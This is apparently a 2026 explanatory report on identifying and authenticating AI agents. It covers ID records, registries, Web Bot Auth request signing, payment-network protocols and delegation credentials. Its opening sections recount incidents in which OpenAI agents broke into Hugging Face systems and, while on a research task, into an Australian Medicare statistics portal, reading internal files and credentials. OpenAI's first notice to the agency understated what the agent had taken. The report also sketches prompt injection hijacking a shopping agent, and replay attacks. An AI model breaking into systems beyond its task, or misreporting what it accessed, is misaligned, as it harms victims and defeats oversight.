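They told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI three days later. Hugging Face recognised the code from its own investigation but had not known about that collection of links, which had been public for more than two months. The discovery shows that someone outside both companies could find evidence linking the attack to OpenAI. But the group already knew who was responsible and had started from visits by OpenAI's agents, so it is less clear that anyone could have done the same in July.

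### The Medicare portal

Because of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for earlier incidents and found one in Australia. In June, an internal agent was working on a question about government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read internal files. The portal did not contain individual patients' records.

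Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

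Other reports date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the breach to the email, but it uses the US date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The interval was 83 days in Australian time.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9–13 July | 19 June |
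| Victim notices | The week of 13 July | After OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI finds its agents' activity | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| From the end of the attack to that notice | 7 days | 83 days |

In both cases the actions happened on the victim's computers, while OpenAI held the records showing whose agents were responsible. No routine process connected the two. Hugging Face at least knew that it had been attacked and had a log to compare. Services Australia did not, so a record of the agent's actions would have been of little use to it. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government would investigate why its systems had failed to detect the breach.

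The agency also had to rely on OpenAI for its first account of the damage, and part of that account was wrong or incomplete. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. But OpenAI's later public statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces in part, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

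These incidents should have been comparatively easy to trace, because OpenAI had set the tasks, run the agents and supplied the models. It did not have to identify a customer or obtain another company's logs. In Chocron and colleagues' example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent, the records needed to trace it belong to different companies. OpenAI also came forward once it had worked out what had happened. A criminal using a downloaded model would have had good reason to keep quiet, and Hugging Face might still be looking for the agent's owner.

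OpenAI attributed its delay in telling Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that it would have been better to send partial information sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Immediate notice would have removed about 29 of the 83 days in the Medicare case, since the other 54 or so had passed before OpenAI's security team documented the breach.

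## What should an agent ID record, and whom should it name?

Services Australia found out whose agent had broken into its portal only because OpenAI emailed to tell it. If an agent presents an ID, the company it is dealing with can look up who is responsible without waiting to be told. Attackers have little reason to present one, so IDs are mostly useful when something goes wrong with an agent doing ordinary business. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what an ID could contain.

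They define an ID as an *identifier* and a set of *attributes*. The identifier is a unique string of characters, like the serial number on a washing machine. An attribute is any information that could help someone decide whether to deal with the agent, or help investigate it later. The ID can include this information or link to it.

### One agent, or every agent of its kind?

The identifier refers to an *instance*, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system, including everything that has happened in it so far. Someone who opens two chats with ChatGPT creates two instances of the same *system*, meaning the model and the software around it. Chan and colleagues compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history, although facts about all 747s are still relevant to its safety.

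Instances of one system can behave very differently, because their users give them different instructions or because an attacker has taken one over. The attacker might use *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a product page. Suppose this makes one shopping agent flood several discussion forums with adverts. A forum that knows only which system the agent belongs to has to put up with the adverts or block everyone who uses that system. With an instance ID, the forum can block just that agent, and the operator can see that all the complaints concern the same agent and stop it.

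Existing credentials don't identify individual agents across sites. An access key identifies the customer or application calling one site, but a second site can't use it to recognise the same agent. A user account doesn't distinguish between two agents that work for the same person.

### A sample record

Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier in two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. They would start with three attributes: a *system card*, which is a document in which the developer describes the system's abilities and known problems; a list of incidents involving the system; and the IDs of any agents that this agent started or that started it.

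The table applies their framework to a shopping agent from an operator called Larder, both invented. The issuer and validity period follow the "agent passport", a similar sample record that Sharif (2026) proposed to the IETF in *Agent Identity Framework*.

| Field | Sample entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | larder-shopper-3.2:8f41c07e | Every site the agent deals with |
| Operator | Larder Ltd, with a contact for urgent complaints | Every site |
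| System | Version 3.2, the name of its model, a link to the system card | Every site |
| Issuer | Larder Ltd, with its digital signature | Every site |
| Valid | 3 December 2026, 14:00 to 18:00 | Every site |
| Incidents, version 3.2 | Four reports of orders for the wrong quantity | Every site |
| Incidents, this agent | One report of excessive requests to a shoe shop | Sites where it wants to buy something |
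| Related agents | Started by larder-shopper-3.2:19b6d2aa | Larder and investigators |
| Instructions and memory | Larder's certificate that it found no planted instructions at 14:05 | Sites see the certificate, not the text |
| Customer | Larder account 552-081 | Larder, and authorities with a legal order |

The customer's instructions show why access has to vary from field to field. They may contain a home address, which the shop has no reason to see, or an attempt to disable the agent's safeguards, which the shop would want to know about. In the sample record, Larder reads the instructions and gives the shop only the result. If the shop insists on an independent auditor, the auditor may have to see the customer's whole conversation. Access rules also can't stop an authorised reader from passing a customer's name to someone else.

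A digital signature can show that a record is genuine, but not that it is correct. Chan and colleagues report that by April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID that linked to that card would still have passed a signature check, even though the card described an older model.

Certificates from outsiders can mislead the people who rely on them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A shop that relies on Larder's certificate would therefore want to know who checks Larder.

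### When does an agent have to show its ID?

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues argue that ID requirements should focus on actions with a direct effect on the world, such as moving large sums of money or contacting people by phone or online message, rather than cover everything an agent does. A government could require banks to obtain an ID before an agent makes a large transfer. For other actions, a site might still serve an agent without an ID but limit how quickly it can send requests.

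A threshold based on payment size is simple, but an agent could split one large payment into many small ones or start other agents to make them. The rule would therefore need to cover the total, which a bank can only calculate if it can tell which payments belong together. The links between related agents would help, as long as the bank is allowed to read them.

The site also has to know that it is dealing with an agent. Chan and colleagues suggested demanding an ID from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA or a similar test, but they expected this to work only for a while. Some agents already get past such tests. A site can require IDs more easily on an interface built for agents, where it can refuse any request without one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests making such interfaces faster or more reliable than ordinary web pages to attract agents to them.

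### Who issues the ID, and who can cancel it?

Sharif describes four kinds of issuer. An agent can issue its own ID, which shows that the same key holder is behind a series of actions, but nobody else vouches for who that is. A company can issue IDs to its own agents, as Larder does. Several companies can agree to accept one another's IDs, or a public service can issue them to anyone.

An operator is well placed to fill in its agents' records because it knows most about them, but it has a commercial reason to leave out incidents. People who run agents on their own computers have no operator to issue an ID, and Chan and colleagues worry that websites might shut them out. They suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt only checks that applicants control a website, not who they are. An equivalent for agents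 would need a further check before a court could use an ID to trace anyone.

Sharif would require the issuer to be able to cancel one agent's ID without logging the customer out or stopping the customer's other agents. He also wants sites to be able to check an ID without contacting the issuer every time, because that would slow everything down. These requirements conflict, since a site that relies on a stored copy of the issuer's key could accept an ID that the issuer cancelled an hour ago. Sharif's sample passport is valid for three months, so he includes a separate check for cancelled IDs. The Larder record expires after four hours, which limits the damage even if a site skips that check.

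A wrongly cancelled ID could stop a business from operating. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, would forbid registrars, the companies that enrol agents, from closing an identity merely because they suspect fraud. A separate body would have to decide. This would protect owners from false accusations, but a forum under attack can't wait for that decision, so the forum would still need to block the agent on its own.

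### The operator, the principal or both?

The public part of the record should name the operator. The operator can usually stop the agent, and most operators are companies that already trade under their own names, so publishing the name only slightly reduces their privacy.

Naming the principal is harder to justify. Sharif's sample passport includes an email address for the principal, "alice", and he intends the passport to accompany every action. Every shop where Alice's agent compared prices would therefore learn whom the agent was working for. Sharif may not regard the field as essential, because his list of a passport's contents leaves it out.

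Drake requires neither name. The field for a human operator's email address is optional in his record, because he wants the system to work for agents that "may not have a responsible human operator". A site could use a record without an address to recognise an agent that had misbehaved before, but a cheated customer could not use it to find someone to sue.

The licence-plate arrangement, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls *identity binding*, lies between these extremes. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. A trusted intermediary can then hold the name and release it only under agreed conditions. With the Larder record, for example, the shop sees the operator's name and can complain at once, while Larder withholds the customer's name until someone has a legal right to it. If the shop needs proof that the customer approved a purchase, a delegation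 credential could provide it.

Some agents have more than one company behind them. If Larder builds its agent on another company's AI service, Chan and colleagues want Larder's ID to include or link to the other company's. In their example of how links help, a scammer's agent starts several more agents, perhaps through different operators, to make fraudulent phone calls. The phone company stores each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get there by tracing IP addresses, so the IDs may only save time. The scammer could also choose an operator that doesn't issue IDs, unless the phone company refuses to connect agents without them.

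### When is it still the same agent?

Suppose a small grocer's purchasing agent has bought stock for a year and drawn no complaints. In January the operator replaces the agent's model. In February the grocer rewrites the agent's instructions and clears its memory, and in March the grocer sells the business. A supplier now has to decide whether the agent's good record still counts.

The answer depends on why the supplier is asking. The new model and instructions matter a great deal if the supplier wants to predict what the agent will do, but the model hardly matters if it wants to know who will pay a disputed bill, because that depends mostly on the sale.

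Chan and colleagues offer tentative rules for some of these changes, though not for the sale in March. An agent that a user saves and later reloads keeps its ID, because earlier incidents may still help explain its behaviour. If the user returns to an earlier point and continues in two directions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original. A combination of two agents also gets a new ID, because the originals may continue separately. A new or retrained model changes the first half of the identifier, so the supplier could see that the system had changed in January.

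Users can easily get around these rules by copying an old conversation into a new session, which gives the agent its old context and a clean ID. The operator could look for such copies by comparing everything its users type, but Chan and colleagues consider this too invasive for anything but high-stakes uses.

Other proposals tie the ID to something that is supposed to stay the same. This table shows what would happen to the grocer's ID under four such choices if nobody added further rules.

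| Change | Legal person | Secret key | Hardware | The model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Same ID | Same ID | Same ID | New ID |
| Memory cleared | Same ID | Same ID | Same ID | Same ID |
| New instructions | Same ID | Same ID | Same ID | Same ID, unless the ID also covers settings |
| New owner | New ID | Same ID, if the key is handed over | Same ID, if the device is handed over | Same ID |
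| Copy on a second computer | Same ID | Same ID, if the key is copied too | Different ID | Same ID |

Tying the ID to a **legal person** is useful in court, because the person responsible for the agent stays the same through every technical change. But the ID doesn't change either, so it can't be used to detect a change in the agent's behavior. It also can't distinguish a badly behaved agent from the same owner's other agents.

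A **private key** can separate them if each agent has its own. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) uses *decentralised identifiers*, which a computer derives from a public key without permission from any central office. Whoever holds the matching private key can prove control of the identifier. But this doesn't prove which agent is using the key, so the grocer could give it to a different program and keep the good record.

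Drake ties the ID to hardware. Many computers contain a security chip with a private key, installed by the manufacturer, that nobody is supposed to be able to copy. Under Drake's rules, each chip can support only one identity within a registry, and closing that identity doesn't free the chip for another. An owner who wants a thousand identities at the highest level of trust has to buy a thousand chips. The ID survives software updates, and the owner can enrol a second device as a backup. If the only enrolled device breaks, the ID is lost for good, because otherwise people could get around the one-identity limit by claiming to have lost a device.

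Under the hardware rule, someone who buys a used computer couldn't register a new agent with its chip, and a company that runs hundreds of agents on one server could give a chip-backed ID to only one of them. Cloud agents usually run on *virtual machines*, simulated computers that share a physical one. The security chips in virtual machines are simulated too, so the cloud company could create as many as it liked, and Drake gives them a lower level of trust. The strongest form of his ID therefore doesn't suit the many consumer agents that run in their operators' clouds very well.

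The fourth choice is the **agent's own make-up**. Ramil and colleagues include this in a framework with four parts: the model's data, its behaviour, a key and an owner. For the first part, they record a *hash* of the model, a short string calculated from the model's data that changes if the data change. All copies of a model have the same hash, so it can identify the release an agent claims to use but not the individual agent. Outsiders also can't recalculate the hash while the agent is running, because the agent's owner doesn't give them the model.

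Ramil and colleagues therefore monitor the agent's behaviour for signs that the owner has swapped the model. In their worked example, a trading agent normally responds in about 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if a response time differs from the norm by more than three standard deviations (45 milliseconds), so 280 milliseconds would trigger it but 230 wouldn't.

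They did not test this on real agents, and they acknowledge that a careful owner could stay within the limits and that network delays could set off false alarms. More measurements would make a swap harder to hide, but judging by Lugoloobi and colleagues' results, a harmless update to the program around the model could also set off an alarm.

The fourth part of the framework links the agent to its owner through a statement the owner signs. Ramil and colleagues say this can prove who is liable, though it can't make anyone pay more than was deposited in advance. But the proof identifies the owner's key, so if the owner registered that key under a pseudonym, a court still needs someone who knows the owner's real name.

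None of the four anchors serves both of the supplier's purposes. An ID could instead stay with the responsible person or company and list each change of model or instructions with its date, so the supplier can decide how much to trust the old record. After a sale, the new owner would get a new ID with a link to the old one. Drake proposes such a link for agents that move between registries, and advises reputation services to give the earlier record less weight.

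### Registries and standards in late 2026

Drake's registry would work like the system for internet domain names. A central authority would set the rules, registry operators would keep the master lists, and competing registrars would enrol agents. The central authority does not yet exist, but Drake runs one registrar, 1id.com, which had enrolled just over 20 test identities by April 2026.

Drake's and Sharif's proposals are both *individual drafts*. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and publication there doesn't imply the IETF's endorsement. A draft lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it. Drake's April version expired on 16 October 2026, and Sharif's August version runs until 27 February 2027. Sharif's draft provides a vocabulary and a list of requirements, but not a message format that programmers could implement directly.

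The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for organisations that use agents. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for advice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* on what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should last or change with each task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation. They planned to begin with agents inside companies and leave for later outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a stranger's agent that an airline wants to identify.

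After more than 600 responses arrived, NIST published ten principles on 27 October, presented in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be limited, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

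The principles cover consumer agents as well as company ones, so NIST has widened its plans since February. It acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles. In November, NCCoE was still inviting comments through the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI.) NIST plans demonstrations and then a practical guide. It has not announced a public registry of agents.

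### Would a registry enable surveillance?

Chan and colleagues warn that sites could use an ID like a cookie to combine what they know about the user behind it. An assistant that keeps one ID for years would reveal a lot about its owner's tastes, health or politics. Hackers could steal the operator's list of which customer is behind each ID, and a government could demand it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could learn which sites a wealthy person's agent visits and plant malicious instructions there.

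Defenders of registration can answer that few people need to see the sensitive parts. Drake's public lookup page would show an agent's registrar and level of trust but not its operator's email address or hardware details. Registrars would have 24 hours to delete their logs of when an agent used its ID. An agent could also prove its level of trust without revealing its identifier. These rules would make casual snooping harder, but they wouldn't stop two shops from comparing the identifiers they had seen or a government from ordering a registrar to open its files.

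Limiting IDs to consequential acts gives more protection, because the information never reaches the register. Alice's agent could compare refrigerators at ten shops without an ID and present one only to buy. The shop she buys from needs her name and address for delivery anyway, so it learns little from the ID. The argument is weaker for contacting people, the other kind of action that Chan and colleagues single out. An employee might use an agent to send a journalist evidence of wrongdoing, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that a loss of anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

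Changing the ID for every errand would also make people harder to track, but a shop could no longer tell whether an agent had behaved well in the past. A partial solution is to let the operator build up a reputation while its customers' agents use short-lived IDs, as in the Larder record. Larder would then have a reason to stop customers who misuse its agents, although a careful customer would not earn a reputation of their own with the shop.

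Chan and colleagues expect pressure to add more information about users to even a limited ID scheme, for example if a pattern of activity turns out to be common among fraudsters. Sites might then turn away innocent people who fit the pattern. If most agents carry IDs and avoid dealing with agents that don't, people who would rather not register may have little choice but to do so.

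## How does a website check that a request comes from a known agent?

Larder's sample record names Larder as the operator, but a shoe shop that receives it still has to check that the visitor came from Larder, because anyone can write Larder's name in a user-agent string. A list of Larder's IP addresses would help, but an operator that rents computers in the cloud uses addresses that belong to the cloud company, and buying its own is expensive. Larder could also agree on a password with each website, but its agents may visit any site on the web.

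The *Web Bot Auth* protocol replaces these methods with digital signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. The operator publishes a public key, its agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. The protocol builds on RFC 9421, an IETF standard from 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request. ChatGPT's agent, whose signature Willison found in his log, uses Web Bot Auth.

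### One signed request

Larder puts its public key in a *key directory*, a small file on its website. Every operator that follows the default arrangement keeps this file in the same place on its own site, so a shop that knows Larder's domain name can find the file.

Suppose one of Larder's agents opens a page about walking boots. Its program adds three headers to the request, which then looks roughly like this (with the long strings cut short and some punctuation left out):

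```
GET /boots/1182
Host: shoes.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="larder.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");
                 created=1796306700; expires=1796307000;
                 keyid="h4TzW9..."; nonce="q83Lz0..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=Vd7Kx2...
```

The label "sig1" ties the three headers together. The other parts work as follows.

| Part | What it does |
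|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Gives the site where Larder publishes its keys |
| "@authority" | Covers the shop's domain name, so the signature fails at any other site |
| "@method" and "@path" | Cover the type of request (GET, which fetches a page) and the page |
| "signature-agent" | Covers Larder's address, so nobody can swap in another operator's |
| created, expires | Set the time limit, in seconds since the start of 1970: here 14:05 to 14:10 UTC on 3 December 2026 |
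| keyid | Picks out the right key in Larder's directory |
| nonce | A random string for one use only |
| tag | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | The string that Larder's private key produced from all the signed parts |

Larder has gone beyond the minimum, because Meunier and Major make the method, path and nonce optional.

The shop's server fetches Larder's key directory and finds the key that matches the ID. It then reassembles the signed parts from the request and uses the key to check whether the signature matches them. The shop stores the key, so it doesn't have to fetch the directory every time. If Larder replaces its key, the shop can still recognise it, because the shop identifies Larder by the directory's address.

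The shop has to record which directory each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on its own site and uses it once, so that the shop stores it. The attacker then signs a request with the same key but gives Larder's address. A shop that looked up keys by their ID alone would accept the signature and attribute the request to Larder. Larder couldn't detect this, and changing its keys wouldn't stop it, because the shop never consults Larder's directory.

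Fetching the directory is also risky because a stranger supplies the address. An attacker could point the shop's server to an enormous file or to a machine inside the shop's network. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the size and duration of these fetches and to refuse internal addresses.

Sometimes the shop can't complete the check, perhaps because Larder's server is down. Meunier and Major want sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than as having an invalid signature. A missing signature shows nothing about the sender, because most web requests are unsigned.

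### Copied requests and stolen keys

Someone who obtains a signed request could send it again, which is called a *replay*. A copy of Larder's request would work for five minutes at most, and only for that page.

The minimum version of the protocol gives much less protection. A signature that covers only the shop's domain name works for any page and any type of request there until it expires, which Meunier and Major recommend should happen within 24 hours. It also doesn't cover the *body*, the part of a request that carries a completed order form. An attacker who copied the signature Larder's agent made while looking at one pair of boots could attach it to an order for forty pairs. Larder could prevent this by also signing a hash of the body. Meunier and Major don't require this because most automated requests only fetch pages, and the extra step would slow down agents that send large files.

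The nonce can stop even a quick replay if the shop records the nonces it has seen and refuses repeats. On a large site, all the servers have to share one up-to-date record.

A stolen private key is more serious than a copied request, because the thief can sign anything in Larder's name. The protocol has no way to cancel a key immediately. Larder can only remove the matching public key from its directory and wait for each site to fetch the new version. Meunier and Major's sample directory lets sites keep their copy for a day, so a thief could pass as Larder at some sites for up to a day after the key is removed.

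### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key matching a public key published at Larder's address signed those parts of the request. The shop can then count Larder's visits, limit them, or complain to whoever runs the address.

The website can't tell whether Larder is honest, or even whether this is the Larder it has heard of. A fraudster could register a similar domain name, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. An operator with a bad record could also abandon its address and set up a new one. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

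The signature doesn't show which AI model is making the request, or whether an AI model is involved at all. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, much as a program can log in with a person's password.

The signature also doesn't identify the customer. Larder can sign for every customer with the same key, so the shop is in the same position as the bank that deals only with Ezra. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a key, because sites could use it to track them. Larder could add a header with an instance ID, like the one in its sample record, and sign that too, but the protocol doesn't require an instance ID. Cloudflare has joined a separate proposal, Trusted Agent Delegation, that would let sites tell an agent's users apart.

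A website can identify who sent a request without knowing whether they had permission to send it. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser that belongs to another company, and the agent and the browser both sign the request. The website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Fingerprint's *Authenticated vs verified vs authorized* (2026) gives the example of a travel site that has confirmed which operator an agent belongs to, but still has to find out whether the customer allowed the agent to book, and up to what price.

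An operator can state the agent's purpose in a signed header, but the signature only shows who made the statement. It also doesn't show how the agent will behave. If an attacker takes over Larder's agent through prompt injection, the agent's program will keep signing its requests.

Most of these omissions are deliberate. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page excludes identifying an agent's user, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and tracking their reputations. It also excludes detecting bots that choose not to take part.

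### What the payment companies add

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know more than the operator's name. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth and add some of the other information the shop needs. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) describes how Cloudflare worked with the two companies on this.

An operator has to register its agent with the payment network, which publishes the agent's key in its own directory. A valid signature therefore shows the shop that Visa or Mastercard has registered the agent. This helps a shop that has never heard of Larder but already relies on Visa.

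The agent also has to declare in the signed part of the request whether it is browsing or paying. The shop might let any registered agent look at boots but apply stricter checks when one tries to buy. Both protocols make the nonce compulsory. Cloudflare rejects a nonce it has recently seen, so a copy of Lohe and Allen's sample request would fail immediately, even though its signature lasts an hour.

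The protocols can also link the agent to a cardholder, so the shop can recognise a returning customer, and they let the shop tell the agent how it expects to be paid. The link should help settle disputes in which the shop would otherwise know only that "Ezra" placed the order. But it doesn't prove that the customer asked for these boots in this size, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions would present the same credentials. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth.

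Know Your Agent (KYA), a protocol from the company Skyfire, focuses on who is behind an agent. According to Akamai, it gives the agent a credential linked to a verified organisation, developer, platform or user. The credential can include the type of business and the agent's purpose, so a publisher could admit a research assistant and refuse an agent that copies articles for resale. The publisher would still rely on the declared purpose, since checking a company's identity doesn't show what it will do with the articles.

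### Who signs and who checks

Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, ChatGPT's agent was the only one of the 30 in their index that signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders by default that the agent was an AI.

More agents signed their requests in 2026. Fingerprint, a company that helps websites identify visitors, marks ChatGPT's agent, OpenAI's Dots, Manus and xAI's Grok Bot as "signed" in its list *Detectable AI Agent Bots*. It gives the same label to Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Browserbase, which both supply browsers for other companies' agents. It marks others "unknown", including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Meta's Muse. An "unknown" label does not rule out signing, because HUMAN used signatures to help verify Muse.

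When an agent uses a browser service, the signature may identify the service but not whose agent it is. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation to the IETF, listed "nice to have" future features, including a way to distinguish between different companies' agents on the same platform while still seeing which platform they share.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some of its agent's requests, under the name agent.bot.goog. Google advises sites to keep using IP addresses and domain-name records as their main check for now. Shopify already lets signed bots make requests at a higher rate, according to the security company CHEQ.

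The number of agents that sign their requests is a poor guide to how much agent traffic is signed. HUMAN Security found that ChatGPT's agent made up 19.8% of the agent traffic it saw in August 2026, up from 6% in July, while Perplexity's Comet made up 40.7%. Amazon says Comet presents itself as ordinary Chrome.

Few sites need to do the checking themselves. Cloudflare, Akamai and the hosting company Vercel verify signatures, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Akamai, for example, fetches the keys and checks the signature before the request reaches the site. It then marks the visitor as a validated bot, and the site decides whether to admit, challenge, delay or block it. But Lumar describes Web Bot Auth as still niche on the open web.

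Signing a request helps only if the verifier is currently checking that kind of signature. Lumar lists AgentCore as signing requests by default, but Fingerprint said in its *Detectable Bots Directory* in September that it had temporarily stopped detecting AgentCore's signatures.

The verifiers also keep directories of the bots and agents they know. Biometric Update reported in November 2026 that Cloudflare's directory had more than 800 entries and was receiving about 50 applications a week. The total includes search-engine crawlers and other conventional bots, so the number of AI agents is smaller.

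### An unfinished standard

Companies have already deployed Web Bot Auth, although the IETF has not finished it. The IETF set up a working group on 23 October 2025 and planned to submit the main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. The group did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September 2026. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* notes that this was the first document the group had adopted, and that adoption does not make it a standard. The current version of the draft expires on 5 March 2027.

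Some of the group's members doubted that identifying bots was the right aim. At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025 (minutes in IETF, 2025), the chairs dropped the detailed presentations they had planned and returned to the purpose of the work. Alissa Cooper asked whether anyone cared about a bot's identity for its own sake, or only as a poor substitute for knowing how it would behave. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an organisation that tests products for the public, using a bot to see the prices that a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices or block it.

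Meunier replied that he wanted bots to get fair access to the web. The signature draft also lets operators choose not to sign their requests. But that choice would not help Consumer Reports much if shops began to refuse unsigned requests.

### Who decides which agents get in?

Anyone can publish a key and sign requests, so a valid signature from an unfamiliar address doesn't help a shop decide whether to admit the agent. The shop needs another source of information, and a verifier's directory is a convenient one. The company that keeps the directory may then have more influence over access than the protocol does.

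Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures themselves but objects to the process for joining Cloudflare's list. An operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes an entry if its traffic dwindles. These conditions keep the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but a new agent may struggle to build up traffic if sites block it for not being on the list. Agent Community wants a neutral directory that doesn't depend on any one verifier.

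In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a general statement of Cloudflare's plans, the company's Jack Galilee, Will Papper and Andrew Galloni defend its approach. They stress that anyone can implement Web Bot Auth and that site owners choose whom to admit and which identity providers to use. They call Cloudflare "one option, not the whole stack". Cloudflare also competes with other verifiers. Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* covers the launch of Fingerprint's own list, which Meunier, who created Web Bot Auth and works for Cloudflare, welcomed.

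The reply is correct about the protocol. SeatGeek's engineers can check a signature from ChatGPT's agent without asking Cloudflare's permission, and a site that dislikes Cloudflare's list can use another. But small operators benefit less from this choice of lists than site owners do. If every verifier has its own list, an operator may have to apply to all of them, and to Visa and Mastercard as well if its agent shops. Many site owners will probably accept their provider's default settings. How much harm the lists do depends on how many honest operators they exclude, and the figure of 50 applications a week doesn't show how many Cloudflare rejects.

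Letting operators describe their own agents would make the lists less important. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator states its identity, its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. Anyone could compile a registry that points to such files, and sites could also read the files directly. A small operator would no longer need a large company to introduce it to sites. But a dishonest operator could put false information in its file, so a cautious site would still want someone to check the contents.

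Critics at the IETF expect that sites will tend to trust the names they know, even with a neutral directory. Gillmor feared that the main effect of Web Bot Auth would be to give well-resourced companies easier access to sites. Mark Nottingham, who presented the case for the work, acknowledged that bots could build up reputations over time and that this could concentrate the market.

Eric Rescorla, who defended anonymous browsing at the same meeting, has since co-written an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). It describes a system that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit the number of requests, without tying a request to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes for each proposal at the group's July meeting. The anonymous system might suit a site whose main worry is too many requests, and it would give the Consumer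 Reports bot a better chance of seeing ordinary prices. It would be less useful to a shop with a disputed order, which would still need to know whom to contact.

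## Can a website hold one user of an agent to account without identifying every user?

In an example from Cloudflare, a bank catches one of Ezra's four clients guessing passwords but can only ban Ezra, which shuts out all four. The same problem would arise if Ezra were an AI agent. The bank could avoid the ban by demanding all four clients' names, but if every site did the same, each would learn who was using Ezra and for what.

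To stop the guessing, the bank only has to distinguish Dev's requests from other users' and keep refusing his. It needs his name only if it wants to sue him or report him to the police. Similarly, Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a site can confirm an agent's authority to do something without necessarily learning who granted it.

### Signed permission

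A *delegation credential* is a checkable statement that a principal has allowed an agent to do certain things for a certain time. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that extends two existing standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. People use OAuth when they let a calendar service read their itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to log in through an *identity provider*, a company that confirms to other sites who someone is.

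Before Ezra can shop for her, Ana logs in to her identity provider, registers Ezra there and signs a permission. Ezra then carries three *tokens*, which are short signed records.

| Token | Where it comes from | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The identity provider, after Ana logs in | Who Ana is, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent ID token | Ana's registration of Ezra | Which agent this is, and perhaps its abilities and limits |
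| Delegation token | Ana, who signs it herself | That Ana allows this agent to do the listed things until a stated time |

The delegation token contains a reference, such as a hash, to each of the other two, so nobody can attach Ana's permission to a different agent. The token can also give an address where a site can check whether she has withdrawn that permission.

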